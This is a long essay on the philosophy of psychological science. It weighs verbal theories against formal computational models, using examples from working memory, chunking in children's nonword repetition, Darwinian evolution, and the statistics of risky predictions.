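Supporters of modelling claim that, among other benefits, it forces people to be specific. Oude Maatman replies that the specific thinking has to come first. To build a useful model of stress, someone must already have worked out in words what stress is. They might do this by analysing concepts, describing a mechanism with the help of a diagram, or reading the history and philosophy of psychology. If the real benefit of modelling is that it makes people think carefully, he says, psychologists could just as well adopt a method whose main aim is careful thinking.

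The modellers' best answer is that authors rarely find the gaps in their own prose, because they know what they meant and read it into what they wrote. Advice to think carefully does not solve this, because someone who has overlooked a gap will usually believe they have been careful. But a programmer who has not decided what happens when the supply of self-control reaches zero will probably notice the omission when the program reaches that point.

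Programming is good at exposing gaps of this kind, which concern how a process works, but not the gaps that worry Oude Maatman, because a program with a variable called "self_control" will run whether or not the variable corresponds to anything in a person. So neither method can replace the other, and the verbal work probably doesn't always have to be finished first. The ego-depletion model above is crude, but it immediately raises the question of how long recovery takes, and the answer might help to show what is recovering.

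Oude Maatman also argues that formal modelling is not necessary, because verbal theories can make risky predictions. They can predict a whole pattern, such as an effect that should appear in two conditions, disappear in a third and reverse in a fourth. They can also predict that something exists and has a particular form, and his example is the double helix structure of DNA.

The DNA example supports theories stated in propositions less than it seems to. Watson and Crick built the double helix as a scale model out of metal parts, using known distances and angles between atoms. They needed something much more exact than ordinary prose, though not a program. The example does support what Oude Maatman says about measurement. Eronen and Bringmann quote the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued that no amount of ingenuity would have led to the structure of DNA before chemists could measure its components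 precisely enough to show that, within each of two pairs, both components always occur in equal amounts.

Oude Maatman does not give an example from psychology of a theory that became specific enough through verbal work alone. He also concedes that formal modelling is "incredibly useful" when a theory is too complex to reason through unaided, though he maintains that it will improve only some of the assumptions that matter. Theories of how people plan, hold a conversation or play chess are very likely to be that complex. His case against relying on models is therefore strongest for theories that link a few poorly defined variables, which are common in social and clinical psychology, and weakest for detailed theories of how people think.

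### Findings and concepts that are not ready

Eronen and Bringmann also doubt that formalising theories will lead to significant advances in psychology, but for a different reason. They think good psychological theories are rare because the subject is extremely difficult, and they identify three obstacles.

The first is a shortage of robust phenomena, meaning patterns that researchers can detect in several independent ways. A theory has to fit all of them, which rules out most of the alternatives. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system lasted so long partly because it was very hard to think of another that fitted centuries of reliable planetary observations equally well. Theories of ego depletion had no such constraints, since the effect itself may not exist.

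Second, psychologists rarely check that their concepts and measures are valid. A review in 1996 found more than 30 concepts related to people's sense of control, and psychologists have added more since. Two people can also both be diagnosed with major depression without sharing a single symptom, partly because sleeping too much and sleeping too little satisfy the same criterion. A model of what causes depression might therefore be a model of several different conditions.

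The third obstacle is that it is hard to change one mental state without changing others. An experimenter testing whether a feeling of lost control causes poor decisions might induce the feeling with an unfair game, but the game may also make people anxious or bored. If they then decide badly, any of these feelings could be the cause.

Eronen and Bringmann conclude that formalising a theory removes none of these obstacles. They recommend more work on finding robust phenomena and clarifying concepts. They point out that discovering biases in human judgement has been useful even though the theories that explain them remain controversial.

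A modeller could reply that concepts and formal theories often improve together, as one of Eronen and Bringmann's own examples suggests. When physicists introduced the word "electron" in the 1890s, it meant a basic unit of electric charge. It now means a particle with a definite charge and a spin of one half, among other properties. Physicists developed this concept through experiments and the mathematics of quantum theory, and they could not have arrived at "spin one half" by clarifying the original definition in words.

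Eronen and Bringmann might not object to this. They praise Robinaugh and colleagues' formal model of panic disorder because it deals with well-established phenomena and defines its main concepts. They also say they prefer formal theories if "formal" just means clear and explicit. Their advice is mainly about when to formalize a theory, and it gives psychologists who study panic attacks or memory much less reason to wait than those who study self-control.

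### Fifty years with a loose framework

Research on working memory is a good test of what a verbal theory can do, because a loose verbal framework has guided much of it since 1974. Alan Baddeley, who proposed the framework with Graham Hitch, defends this approach in *Working Memory* (2012). As a student in the 1950s, he learned about two ideals of a scientific theory. One was Newton's physics, with its laws, equations and predictions. The other was the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's idea that a theory is like a map, which organises what people know and helps them explore further.

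Baddeley's first published experiment tried to decide between two theories of how rats learn. The result matched his prediction, but by the time it appeared, researchers were abandoning the debate because neither side could win it. He later judged a theory mainly by whether it leads to good questions that experiments can answer. He compares Newton to an architect and Darwin to an explorer, and thinks a young field needs explorers first.

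Baddeley and Hitch began by asking what short-term memory is for. In one experiment, people solved reasoning problems while trying to remember strings of digits. The longest strings made them about 50% slower, but they still got only about 5% of the problems wrong. If reasoning depended entirely on the store that holds the digits, filling it should have impaired their reasoning much more. Baddeley and Hitch therefore divided working memory into three parts: a central executive that controls attention, a phonological loop that holds speech sounds briefly and refreshes them through silent rehearsal, and a visuo-spatial sketchpad for images and locations.

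The theory that people keep words in memory by silently saying them produced two predictions without any equations. People should remember fewer long words than short ones, and this difference should disappear if they have to keep saying "the" aloud, because they can no longer rehearse. Experiments found both effects.

A more surprising prediction concerned a patient known as PV, who could repeat back only two digits but was otherwise intellectually unimpaired. Baddeley and his colleagues wondered whether people need the loop to learn new words. PV learned to pair familiar Italian words as well as other people did. But after ten attempts she had learned none of the Russian words, while everyone in the comparison group had learned them all. She was only one patient, but it is hard to see why anyone would have expected this result without the idea of a loop.

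Experimenters have also shown some of the framework's predictions to be wrong. In 2000, Baddeley added a fourth part, the episodic buffer, which combines information from different sources. He expected this to require attention, so counting backwards should make it especially hard to remember which colour went with which shape. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) report that counting backwards harmed memory for the combinations no more than memory for the colours or shapes alone. They changed the framework so that information could reach the buffer without going through the central executive. In the most recent revision, *Awareness as the heart of working memory*, Allen, Baddeley and Hitch (2026) rename the buffer the "awareness buffer" and put it at the centre of the system.

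Modellers object that a framework this loose can accommodate almost any result. Baddeley and Hitch originally assumed that the sounds in the loop fade with time. When later experiments cast doubt on this, Baddeley replied that the loop works equally well if the sounds interfere with each other instead. He sees this flexibility as an advantage of a broad framework. To modellers, it suggests that the loop is not yet a definite theory, and they have counted 144 ways to program it. Baddeley calls his account of working memory "a relatively loose theoretical framework" and accepts that it is not precise enough for specific predictions. The successful experiments tested claims that he and his colleagues had added to the framework, such as the one about silent rehearsal.

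The framework also left a large gap because it did not explain how people remember the order of a list. In 1968, before he and Hitch proposed the framework, Baddeley had used a verbal argument to rule out the obvious answer, that each item reminds people of the next. He gave people lists such as D, F, V, K, P, L, in which D, V and P sound similar. If each letter is the cue for the next, people should confuse the letters that follow D, V and P. Instead they mostly confused D, V and P themselves.

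Researchers needed computer models to make progress on what does happen in the phonological loop. A program that Neil Burgess and Hitch published in 1992 reproduced the loop's main effects. It also generated errors of order and showed how accuracy varies with position in the list, neither of which the verbal version of the theory had addressed. Hitch and colleagues credit such programs with advancing their understanding of the loop, but add that the programs contain nothing like a central executive, so they need extra assumptions to explain how people use the loop for tasks such as mental arithmetic.

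Fifty years of productive research show that a verbal framework can be very useful, but they are weaker evidence that it is true. Baddeley attributes the framework's wide use to its simplicity and to a few experimental methods that are easy to learn, and a false framework could have had both advantages.

### Natural selection in prose and in mathematics

Darwin's theory of natural selection is the standard example of a powerful theory in prose. *On the Origin of Species* contains no equations. Darwin argued that individuals vary, that they pass on some of their differences to offspring, and that more are born than can survive. Those with helpful differences are more likely to survive and breed, so these differences become more common. Eronen and Bringmann cite this as a theory with well-defined concepts and no mathematics. They also stress how much reliable evidence, which anyone could check,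 Darwin had collected from fossils, the birds of the Galápagos and the breeding of domestic animals.

But Darwin's account had a gap that was hard to see in prose. He did not know how heredity works, and like most people at the time he thought offspring were usually a blend of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute any useful new trait. If parents pair up at random and each child is exactly midway between its parents, the variance in a trait halves in every generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth remains. Natural selection would soon have almost no variation to act on, unless new variation kept appearing at an enormous rate.

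The solution came from Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, which showed that parents pass on separate units of heredity that do not blend. In 1908 G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg independently showed that, if mating is random and nothing else interferes, the frequency of each unit stays the same from one generation to the next, so the variation persists.

Between about 1918 and 1932, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out mathematically how natural selection changes the frequency of a gene. In the simplest case, individuals with a certain gene leave 1% more offspring than those without it, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% per generation. The gene then takes about 1,400 generations to spread from one individual in a thousand to 999 in a thousand. Nobody could have worked out from Darwin's prose whether a gene with such a small advantage would take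 a thousand generations to spread or a million.

By 1900 most biologists accepted that species have common ancestors, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause of evolution. These calculations, along with new experiments and field studies, helped to change their minds.

Darwin's theory therefore supports Oude Maatman's claim that a theory in prose can be specific enough to test and to guide research for decades. It also supports the modellers' claim that when a theory is in prose, readers can miss whether a process can do what its author says it does. Verbal analysis of Darwin's terms would probably not have solved this problem, because he lacked a fact about heredity and some algebra. Fisher, Haldane and Wright could work out the consequences on paper, so they did not need a running program.

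## Does prose fix what a theory predicts?

Fisher, Haldane and Wright worked out consequences of natural selection that nobody could have learned just by reading Darwin's prose. Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky's *Introduction* (2018) to a textbook on modelling gives a similar example from astronomy. Copernicus and Kepler could both explain in words that Mars sometimes seems to reverse direction in the night sky because the Earth overtakes it. Copernicus thought the planets moved in circles and Kepler thought they moved in ellipses, but one has to calculate to find out how much this changes the predictions. Kepler's ellipses cut the error in the predicted position of Mars from about one degree to almost nothing.

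Psychologists can test how far a verbal theory's wording determines its predictions by programming the theory and comparing what the program does with what the theorists expected. Three such attempts concern short-term memory for words and letters. The verbal theories in this area are clearer than most in psychology, so their wording is more likely to determine what they predict.

### One phonological loop, 144 programs

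In the original version of the phonological loop, as Hitch and colleagues describe it, speech sounds decay rapidly unless a person refreshes them by silent rehearsal. Lewandowsky and Farrell, in their textbook *Computational Modeling in Cognition*, found at least 144 ways to program this account, even though it seems definite.

It doesn't take many open questions to reach a number like that. Four questions with two possible answers each and two with three answers give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. As an illustration, here are six questions that the description above leaves open:

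- Does a sound lose the same amount of strength every second, or the same proportion?
- Do all words fade at the same rate?
- Does one silent repetition restore a word completely, or only partly?
- Do people rehearse the whole list in order, only the newest word, or words at random?
- Do words keep fading while the person recites the list?
- When a word has faded, does the person leave a gap, make up a word, or say another word from the list?

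Some of these choices may hardly matter, but the order of rehearsal can decide whether the theory predicts one of its best-known results, that people remember fewer long words than short ones. Suppose a short word takes 0.3 seconds to say and a long one 0.6, and someone has to remember a list of five short words or five long ones. If they rehearse the whole list in order, they repeat each short word every 1.5 seconds and each long word only every 3 seconds, so long words fade for twice as long between repetitions.

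But if the words arrive at a fixed pace and the person repeats only the newest one, the earlier words fade for the same time whatever their length, so rehearsal no longer favours short words. Short words regain an advantage if memories also fade during recall, because a list of long words takes longer to recite. The claim that people keep words in memory by silently saying them therefore predicts the effect of word length only when combined with assumptions about how people rehearse and when memories fade.

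Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer have since written that most ways of programming a verbal theory produce unintended predictions, which usually do not fit the data either. This is a more serious problem than the existence of 144 possible programs, because if all 144 made the same predictions, the prose would have settled everything that an experiment could test.

The count need not trouble Baddeley, who defends the phonological loop as part of a loose framework and expects researchers to fill in the details as they go. It does matter to anyone who says they have tested "the" phonological loop, because a failed prediction is evidence only against the versions that make it. The theory's supporters can reply that they had a different version in mind.

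### A verbal theory with a formula

The time-based resource-sharing theory is a harder case for the modellers because it is stated much more exactly. Pierre Barrouillet, Valérie Camos and their colleagues developed it to explain what happens when people have to remember and think at the same time. In a typical experiment, a person sees a letter, does a few quick sums, sees another letter, does more sums, and then tries to recall all the letters in order. In a review of 14 data sets, scores on tasks like this had a correlation of 0.72 with general reasoning ability, so the two share about half their variance.

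According to the theory, memories decay with time, but paying attention to a memory restores it. Barrouillet and Camos call this refreshing. Attention can do only one thing at a time, so nobody can refresh a letter while working out a sum. People therefore switch rapidly between the two and refresh the letters in the gaps between sums. (In *Two systems of maintenance in verbal working memory*, Camos describes a later version of the theory that adds a phonological loop, which gives people another way to keep words in memory.)

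The theory even includes a formula. Cognitive load is the share of the available time during which the other task occupies attention:

load = (time per step × number of steps) ÷ total time

If someone has 2 seconds to do two sums, and each sum occupies attention for 600 milliseconds, the load is 1.2 ÷ 2, or 0.6. With 4 seconds for the same two sums, it falls to 0.3. With four sums in 4 seconds, it is 0.6 again.

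Barrouillet and his colleagues predicted that people would remember less as the load rose, whether because the steps came faster or each took longer. They also predicted that the number of steps would make no difference if the load stayed the same, since each extra step, during which memories decay, also brings extra time to refresh them. For example, four sums in 4 seconds should impair memory no more than two sums in 2 seconds. Their experiments supported these predictions.

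In 2011, Oberauer and Lewandowsky turned the theory into a program. They disagreed with the theory's claim that decay causes forgetting in working memory, but they admired its clarity and wanted to know what it implied. Their program stores a list as links between each letter and a marker for its position, and these links weaken constantly. Whenever attention is free, the program retrieves the first letter, strengthens its link and moves on to the next, spending about 80 milliseconds on each.

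They then simulated an experiment with 200 subjects. Each step in the distracting task took 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 seconds, and the free time after it was 0, 0.1, 0.6, 1.2 or 2 seconds. The 15 combinations gave loads from 0.13 to 1. The simulated subjects did one, four or eight steps after each letter, or none for comparison.

The theory's main prediction held up. Memory fell in a nearly straight line as load rose, which nobody could have been sure of before running the program. But the number of steps did matter at high loads, where the simulated subjects remembered clearly less after four steps than after one, and a little less again after eight. At low loads it made hardly any difference.

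### Why the number of steps matters

A toy rule that follows a single memory shows where the verbal reasoning went wrong. It leaves out most of what the program does.

Let s be the strength of the memory, with a maximum of 1. During a step, the memory decays to a fraction d of its strength, so s becomes ds. Refreshing then closes a fraction r of the gap between ds and 1. One step and the break after it therefore turn s into

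r + (1 − r)ds

When the load is low, the memory decays little and there is plenty of time to refresh it, so d and r are both high. When the load is high, both are low. Starting from full strength, the rule gives these results:

| Load | d | r | After 1 step | After 4 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

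In both cases the memory approaches a level at which each break restores exactly what each step destroys. This level is r ÷ (1 − (1 − r)d), or about 0.98 at low load and 0.38 at high load. Barrouillet and his colleagues reasoned as though decay and refreshing were in balance from the beginning. This is nearly right at low load, because the memory reaches that level almost at once. At high load it has much further to fall and takes several steps to get there.

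Starting the memory at a different strength would not rescue the prediction. The balance point changes with the load, so no single starting strength makes the number of steps irrelevant at every load. For example, if the memory started at 0.38 instead of 1, extra steps would do no harm at high load, but at low load they would strengthen the memory towards 0.98. The number of steps does stop mattering if refreshing always restores a memory completely (r = 1), but then the load doesn't matter either, and the theory no longer makes its main prediction.

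Oberauer and Lewandowsky made a similar argument about their program, and it is more important than the simulation itself. They recognised that they might have missed a version of the theory that behaved as its authors expected. Their argument gives a general reason why no version can, so the result applies to the theory and not only to their program.

The toy rule can be worked through with a pencil, so an exact specification could have exposed the mistake about the number of steps. Other results would have been much harder to find without running the program. When refreshing a letter, the program sometimes retrieves the wrong one and strengthens that instead, and the right letter is then almost impossible to recover. More free time does not help, because the program keeps refreshing the wrong letter.

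Oberauer and Lewandowsky also built a simpler version in which no memory could become too weak to recall, and it still forgot letters. Older letters had decayed for longer than newer ones, so the program often recalled a newer letter when it should have recalled an older one. Forgetting in this program came mostly from the relative strength of the memories, whereas most people who talk about decay imagine a memory fading until it is gone.

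Barrouillet and his colleagues found that 14-year-olds remembered more than 8-year-olds even when the distracting task was adjusted to each group's reading speed. They thought younger children remember less partly because they refresh their memories more slowly. But the program reproduced the results with the same refreshing speed at both ages, as long as the younger children's memories started out weaker and decayed faster. Refreshing may still get faster with age, but the experiment can't show that it does.

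### A success the theory had not earned

The program would have improved the theory if experiments had shown that extra steps do harm at high load, but the published data showed the opposite. In experiments that Oberauer and Lewandowsky reported in 2008, people said a word aloud after each letter they had to remember. Saying the word three times did no more harm than saying it once, even though the load was high.

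The verbal theory appeared to predict this result, but the program showed that it does not. Barrouillet and his colleagues had therefore credited their theory with a success that came from a mistake in their reasoning. The mistake would have been hard to discover by experiment, because the prediction agreed with the data.

Later experiments added to the evidence against the theory. When people had to say three different words after each letter, they remembered less than when they said only one. The theory has no obvious explanation for this, because it is about how long a step occupies attention, not what the step contains. The results fit better with the rival view that people forget because new material interferes with what they are trying to remember. On that view, repeating a word adds little new material.

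Oberauer and Lewandowsky tried to help the theory by adding assumptions. The program came closest to the data when they assumed that repeating a word requires no attention, which leaves all the time free for refreshing. But to match an earlier experiment, they had assumed that people who kept saying "ba" needed about 200 milliseconds of attention each time. They admitted that the two assumptions contradict each other.

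Even with this help, the program matched only the average scores. It predicted that distraction would hardly affect the first letter and would do more harm to letters later in the list, but people showed no such pattern. The program always starts refreshing from the first letter, so that letter gets the most protection. When Oberauer and Lewandowsky tried the only other order of refreshing that had given reasonable results, the first letter was still protected.

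The program did not settle whether memories decay. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence and found decay untenable as an explanation for verbal material. *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* (2018) still described the choice between decay and interference as actively debated. The program did make it harder for either side to misjudge which results support a theory of decay and refreshing.

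### Made-up words

In a study of children, the reverse happened. A verbal theory's predictions partly failed, and then a program based on the same theory matched the data. Jones, Gobet and colleagues (2014), in *Why computational models are better than verbal theories*, asked 25 children aged five and six to repeat made-up words, or nonwords. Children who do this well tend to have larger vocabularies a year later, and difficulty with it is a common sign of language impairment.

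The theory was chunking, which the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956. As people become familiar with items that occur together, they group them into a single unit, or chunk. Short-term memory can hold only a few chunks at a time. A child who knows "where's" and "mummy" as units can hold "where's mummy" as two chunks, while one who knows only smaller pieces of these words might need five and is more likely to forget some. Nobody has a ready-made chunk for a whole nonword, but a nonword may contain familiar pieces.

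Jones and colleagues used three sets of nonwords that differed in how much they resembled real words. They derived three predictions from the theory:

| Prediction | Children | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Among three-syllable nonwords, children repeat the most wordlike best and the least wordlike worst | Partly confirmed: the most wordlike set beat the least wordlike, but the middle set did not differ reliably from either | Same pattern |
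| Among the most wordlike nonwords, longer ones are harder | Confirmed for two, three and four syllables | Same pattern |
| Nonwords that contain a real word ("bathesis") are easier than near-copies that do not ("fathesis") | Not confirmed: t(24) = 0.64, p = .527 | No reliable difference: t(23) = 1.62, p = .118 |

The p-value of .527 means that if the real words made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the children's scores would occur by chance about half the time.

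The program, CLASSIC, starts with only the individual speech sounds of English. It learns from transcripts of 12 mothers talking to their two- and three-year-olds, averaging about 25,500 utterances per mother. To imitate a child growing up, Jones and colleagues gradually mixed in speech to older children and sentences from storybooks such as "Snow White". They trained a separate copy on each mother's speech.

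CLASSIC breaks each utterance into as few chunks as possible, then joins neighbouring chunks to make new ones. At first it needs three chunks for "cat", one for each sound, but after processing the word a few times it needs only one.

The program's short-term memory lasts 2 seconds. It takes 400 milliseconds to recognise a chunk, plus 30 for each sound after the first, so "cat" as a single chunk takes 460 milliseconds. Five chunks of that size take 2.3 seconds, which exceeds the limit, so the chance of handling each one correctly falls to 2 ÷ 2.3, or 87%. A program that has stored larger chunks can fit more speech into 2 seconds, so it learns faster.

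To make the program speak, Jones and colleagues added a rule by which it pronounces familiar chunks more reliably. It pronounces a chunk with a frequency of 100 correctly half the time, one with a frequency of 1,000 three-quarters of the time, and one with a frequency of 10,000 every time. Before applying the rule, the program divides each chunk's frequency by the number of chunks in the nonword, so it is less likely to pronounce a nonword correctly if it is made of many small chunks.

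CLASSIC's average scores on the six groups of nonwords correlated at 0.92 with the children's and typically differed from them by about 5 percentage points. The simulation results also suggest why the six real words inside nonwords (bath, blame, kiss, ref, speed and trash) had not helped. CLASSIC usually learned "bath" and "kiss" as part of a single chunk, but did so for "speed" in only 9% of runs and for "ref" in 1%. Five-year-olds may not have heard most of these words often enough. An earlier study found that the real words did help children aged ten and eleven, which fits this explanation.

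### Did the program rescue the theory?

Jones and colleagues conclude that researchers can properly check the predictions of chunking only with a program. They are right that their third prediction did not follow from the theory alone, because it also depended on the assumption that the children knew the six words well. The program replaced this assumption with an estimate based on real speech.

But a simpler check would have raised the same doubt. A database of words in children's books, which Jones and colleagues also consulted, lists "bath" with a frequency of 257, "ref" with 8 and "trash" with 0. Anyone who looked up the six words before the experiment could have seen that at least two were poor choices. The database would not have been enough by itself, because it lists "speed" and "blame" as moderately common, while CLASSIC rarely learned either as a unit. The program therefore adds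 some information, but less than the paper's title suggests.

The failure is also less clear than it looks. With 25 children, an experiment like this has a good chance of detecting the benefit of a real word only if that benefit is about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The program's agreement with the children on this point has a similar problem. CLASSIC did somewhat better on nonwords that contained a real word, by 0.33 standard deviations against 0.13 for the children. The program's difference was not statistically significant because Jones and colleagues based the test on 24 runs. They had good reasons for this, since they wanted to match the number of children and the runs were not very independent of each other. But researchers can run a program as often as they like, and with 100 independent runs a difference of the same size would give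 a t of 3.3, which is clearly significant. Comparing effect sizes is therefore better than saying that neither the children nor the program showed an effect.

The rule about pronunciation raises a further doubt, because it was not part of Miller's theory. On average, CLASSIC needed 3.2 chunks for the most wordlike three-syllable nonwords and 3.9 for the least wordlike. If a nonword has eight sounds, these take about 1.4 and 1.7 seconds, within the 2-second limit. The limit only starts to matter at about five chunks. Most of the program's errors on three-syllable nonwords therefore presumably came from the pronunciation rule and not from the limit on short-term memory. Chunking still matters, because the rule penalises nonwords that need more chunks, but the program's success is not simply evidence for the theory that short-term memory holds a limited number of chunks.

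The program Jones and colleagues used is the same as EPAM-VOC, which three of them had published in 2007, so they did not invent it to save the theory. They took its timings from research of the 1970s and 1980s, and supported the pronunciation rule with separate evidence that children master sounds earlier if they use them often. These facts make it less likely that they adjusted the program until it fitted the new data.

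In general, though, researchers should be more suspicious when a program removes a theory's failure than when it removes a success. Oberauer and Lewandowsky had no reason to want their program to reproduce the prediction about the number of steps. A theorist whose prediction has just failed has a strong reason to look for a version that fits, and if there are 144 versions to choose from, one may well fit by luck. A theorist working in prose has the same freedom, and can say that the prediction never followed from the theory. But one who uses a program at least has to commit to a particular explanation of the failure, which others can test. CLASSIC implies, for example, that five- and six-year-olds should find the nonwords containing "bath" and "kiss" easier than those containing "ref" and "trash".

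### Telling the theory from the programming

If programs always contain choices that the theorists never made, someone has to decide which of a program's choices belong to the theory. *Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) discusses this problem for large programs meant to model a whole mind. Rosenbloom has worked on such programs, including Soar, for more than 40 years. He describes the theory as only part of the program, and the rest as "implementation details" needed to make it run. But the programs rarely come with a separate design that shows which part is which, so the boundary "remains fuzzy".

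Researchers seem to have some idea of the theory apart from the code, since they will call two programs in different languages the same architecture. Rosenbloom compares the program's details to the auxiliary hypotheses described by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. This lets the theory's supporters credit the core when the program succeeds and blame a detail when it fails.

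Lewandowsky warned in *The Rewards and Hazards of Computer Simulations* (1993) that code may accidentally differ from the theory it is supposed to implement. Detecting such a difference requires an independent statement of what the code should do.

One way to find out whether a detail matters is to change it and run the program again. Oberauer and Lewandowsky did this for several of the choices in their memory program:

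| Choice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Represent 81 different items | The exact number made little difference |
| Refresh from the first letter, starting again after every interruption | Matched the main results |
| Carry on after an interruption, and start again only when a new letter arrives | Gave very similar results |
| Refresh only the newest letter, or letters at random | Removed the advantage that people show for the first letters in a list |
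| Record the order of letters by making earlier ones stronger | Could not produce a working version of the theory |

None of these choices appears in the verbal theory. The number of items is clearly a matter of programming. But the order of refreshing determines which letters people are predicted to remember best, so it makes sense to count it as part of the theory, even though it looks equally minor. In Guest and Martin's terms, it should move from the implementation to the specification.

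A theory's predictions can depend on a seemingly minor mathematical detail. Farrell and Lewandowsky's *Introduction* describes two theories of how people learn to sort cartoon faces into families. In one, people compare a new face with the average of the family. In the other, they compare it with each member they have seen and combine the results. Depending on how quickly similarity falls with distance, the two theories can make the same predictions despite their different descriptions.

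Suppose that two members of a family have noses 2 and 4 centimetres long, and a new face has a nose of 5 centimetres. The new nose differs from the average nose by 2 centimetres, and from the two individual noses by 3 and 1 centimetres, which also average 2. If similarity falls by the same amount with every centimetre, both theories therefore give the same answer. If similarity halves with every centimetre, the comparison with the average gives 0.25, while the separate comparisons give 0.125 and 0.5, which average 0.31. Farrell and Lewandowsky report that a curve of this general kind is crucial to the success of the theory that uses separate comparisons. Someone describing that theory in words could easily leave the curve out.

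Changing one detail at a time can miss details that matter only in combination, and large programs contain far too many combinations to try. Researchers can still treat the details they know to matter the same way whether a program succeeds or fails. If CLASSIC had failed to match the children's scores, a supporter of chunking could reasonably have blamed the pronunciation rule or the estimate of the speech the children had heard. So if the rule produces most of CLASSIC's errors, the match should be attributed to chunking, the rule and the estimate together.

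## How risky a test can words, equations and programs face?

CLASSIC's scores matched the children's closely. How strongly such a match supports a theory depends on how likely the match would have been if the theory were false. In 1967 Paul Meehl argued that most successful predictions in psychology provide very little support, because psychologists usually predict only the direction of a difference.

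### The price of a prediction

Meehl observed that two groups of people almost always differ at least slightly, often for reasons unrelated to the theory being tested. A large enough study will therefore find a difference, and a false theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly.

Serlin and Lapsley's *Rationality in Psychological Research* describes a paradox in which greater precision makes tests weaker in psychology but stronger in physics. Suppose a theory is false, and the real difference between two groups is a trivial 0.05 standard deviations, equally likely to be in either direction. With 50 people in each group, the chance of a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction is about 3%. With 10,000 in each group, it is about 47%, so the false theory is much more likely to pass the more precise test.

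Physicists usually predict a number, so more precise measurement makes their tests harder to pass. If a psychologist predicts a difference of 0.30 standard deviations and the real one is 0.05, a study with 50 people per group will give a result compatible with 0.30 about three-quarters of the time. With 10,000 per group, it almost never will.

But a big enough study will also reject a theory that predicts 0.30 when the true value is 0.29, and most exact theories in psychology are simplifications that can't be expected to get closer than that. Serlin and Lapsley proposed a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide in advance how close a result has to be to the prediction.

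Some simple arithmetic shows how much a success is worth. Suppose someone thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false, and that a true theory always predicts correctly. Let f be the chance that the prediction would come true even if the theory were false. After a success, belief in the theory should rise from 50% to

1 ÷ (1 + f)

| What the theory correctly predicted | f | Belief afterwards |
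|---|---|---|
| One difference in a given direction | 1/2 | 67% |
| Five independent differences, each in a given direction | 1/32 | 97% |
| The order of four group averages, if all orders were equally likely | 1/24 | 96% |
| A number that a false theory would match 5% of the time | 1/20 | 95% |

Modellers can point out that one numerical prediction tests a theory nearly as severely as five directional ones. Defenders of verbal theories can reply that a theory stated in words can easily yield five directional predictions, or one about the order of four groups.

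The reply depends heavily on the word "independent". Suppose people do worse on five different tasks after resisting cookies, as ego depletion predicts. A loss of motivation would probably impair all five tasks too, so the five results support ego depletion over that rival hardly more than one result would.

### When the instrument may be at fault

In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues discuss a theory that coffee makes people alert. A researcher measures alertness with a game, and people do worse at it after coffee because some become jittery. Many people would blame the game and keep the theory.

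This is holistic underdetermination again, and the same arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose an instrument has a 50% chance of being invalid, and an invalid instrument gives the predicted number 5% of the time whether or not the theory is true. If the theory is true, its prediction fails only when the instrument is invalid and misses the number, which happens 47.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.95). If the theory is false, the prediction fails 95% of the time. A failure is therefore twice as likely if the theory is false, so belief in the theory falls only from 50% to 33%, whereas with a perfectly trustworthy instrument it would fall to zero.

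Making the prediction more exact doesn't help with this. If the theory had predicted only a direction, the two chances of failure would have been 25% and 50%, and belief would again have fallen to 33%. On these assumptions, belief after a failure is q ÷ (1 + q), where q is the chance that the instrument is invalid, so it doesn't depend on how precise the prediction is.

Precision still matters a great deal when the prediction succeeds. Even with the doubtful instrument, belief rises to 91% after a successful numerical prediction but only to 60% after a successful directional one.

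Oude Maatman holds that results from an invalid instrument should have no bearing on a theory, whether or not they agree with it. That is right if researchers know the instrument is invalid, but usually they only suspect it. In that case, a result that matches an exact prediction is evidence for both the theory and the instrument, because an invalid instrument would probably have given a different result. In the example, the chance that the instrument is valid also rises from 50% to 91%.

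Oude Maatman's case is stronger for failed predictions, which are what critics of weak theories mostly worry about. If psychologists want these failures to count against a theory, they should improve their instruments before they make their predictions more exact. He warns that validating instruments could go on forever, because every validation experiment rests on further assumptions. But researchers don't need to be certain that an instrument is valid. If they can reduce the chance that it is invalid from 50% to 10%, a failed prediction will lower belief in the theory to 9%.

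### Why a good fit may be no evidence

Modellers often adjust a model's free parameters until it matches data they already have, then present the close match as support. This is easier than predicting a number in advance. In 2000 Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that this practice is a mistake, because a good fit doesn't show three things readers need to know: how many possible results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely those results were in the first place.

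Suppose people recall 80% of a list after one second, 64% after two and 41% after four. One model holds that memory falls by a fixed proportion every second. That proportion is its only free parameter, and the first score sets it at a fifth. The model then correctly predicts the other two scores. A second model is a curve with three free parameters, a + bt + ct², where t is the delay. It also fits all three scores exactly, but it would have fitted 20%, 90% and 50% just as well.

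Both fits are perfect, but only the first is evidence. Even the first would be weak evidence if each score were uncertain by 30 points, because the data would then rule out very little. Roberts and Pashler's third item matters when a theory rules out only results that nobody expected anyway, such as people remembering more of the list as time passes.

In the earlier formula, a model that can fit any result has an f of 1, so fitting the data leaves belief at 50%. If the model could fit nine plausible results out of ten, fitting the data raises belief to 53%. Such a model has passed an easier test than the sentence "people will do worse on the puzzle after resisting cookies", which raises belief to 67% if it proves correct. Programming a theory can therefore make it less testable, if the program has many free parameters and the modeller can choose them after seeing the data.

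Roberts later wrote in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology* (Science 2.0) that psychologists had been supporting mathematical theories this way for more than 50 years and were still doing so. The same worry applies on a much larger scale to neural networks fitted to human choices.

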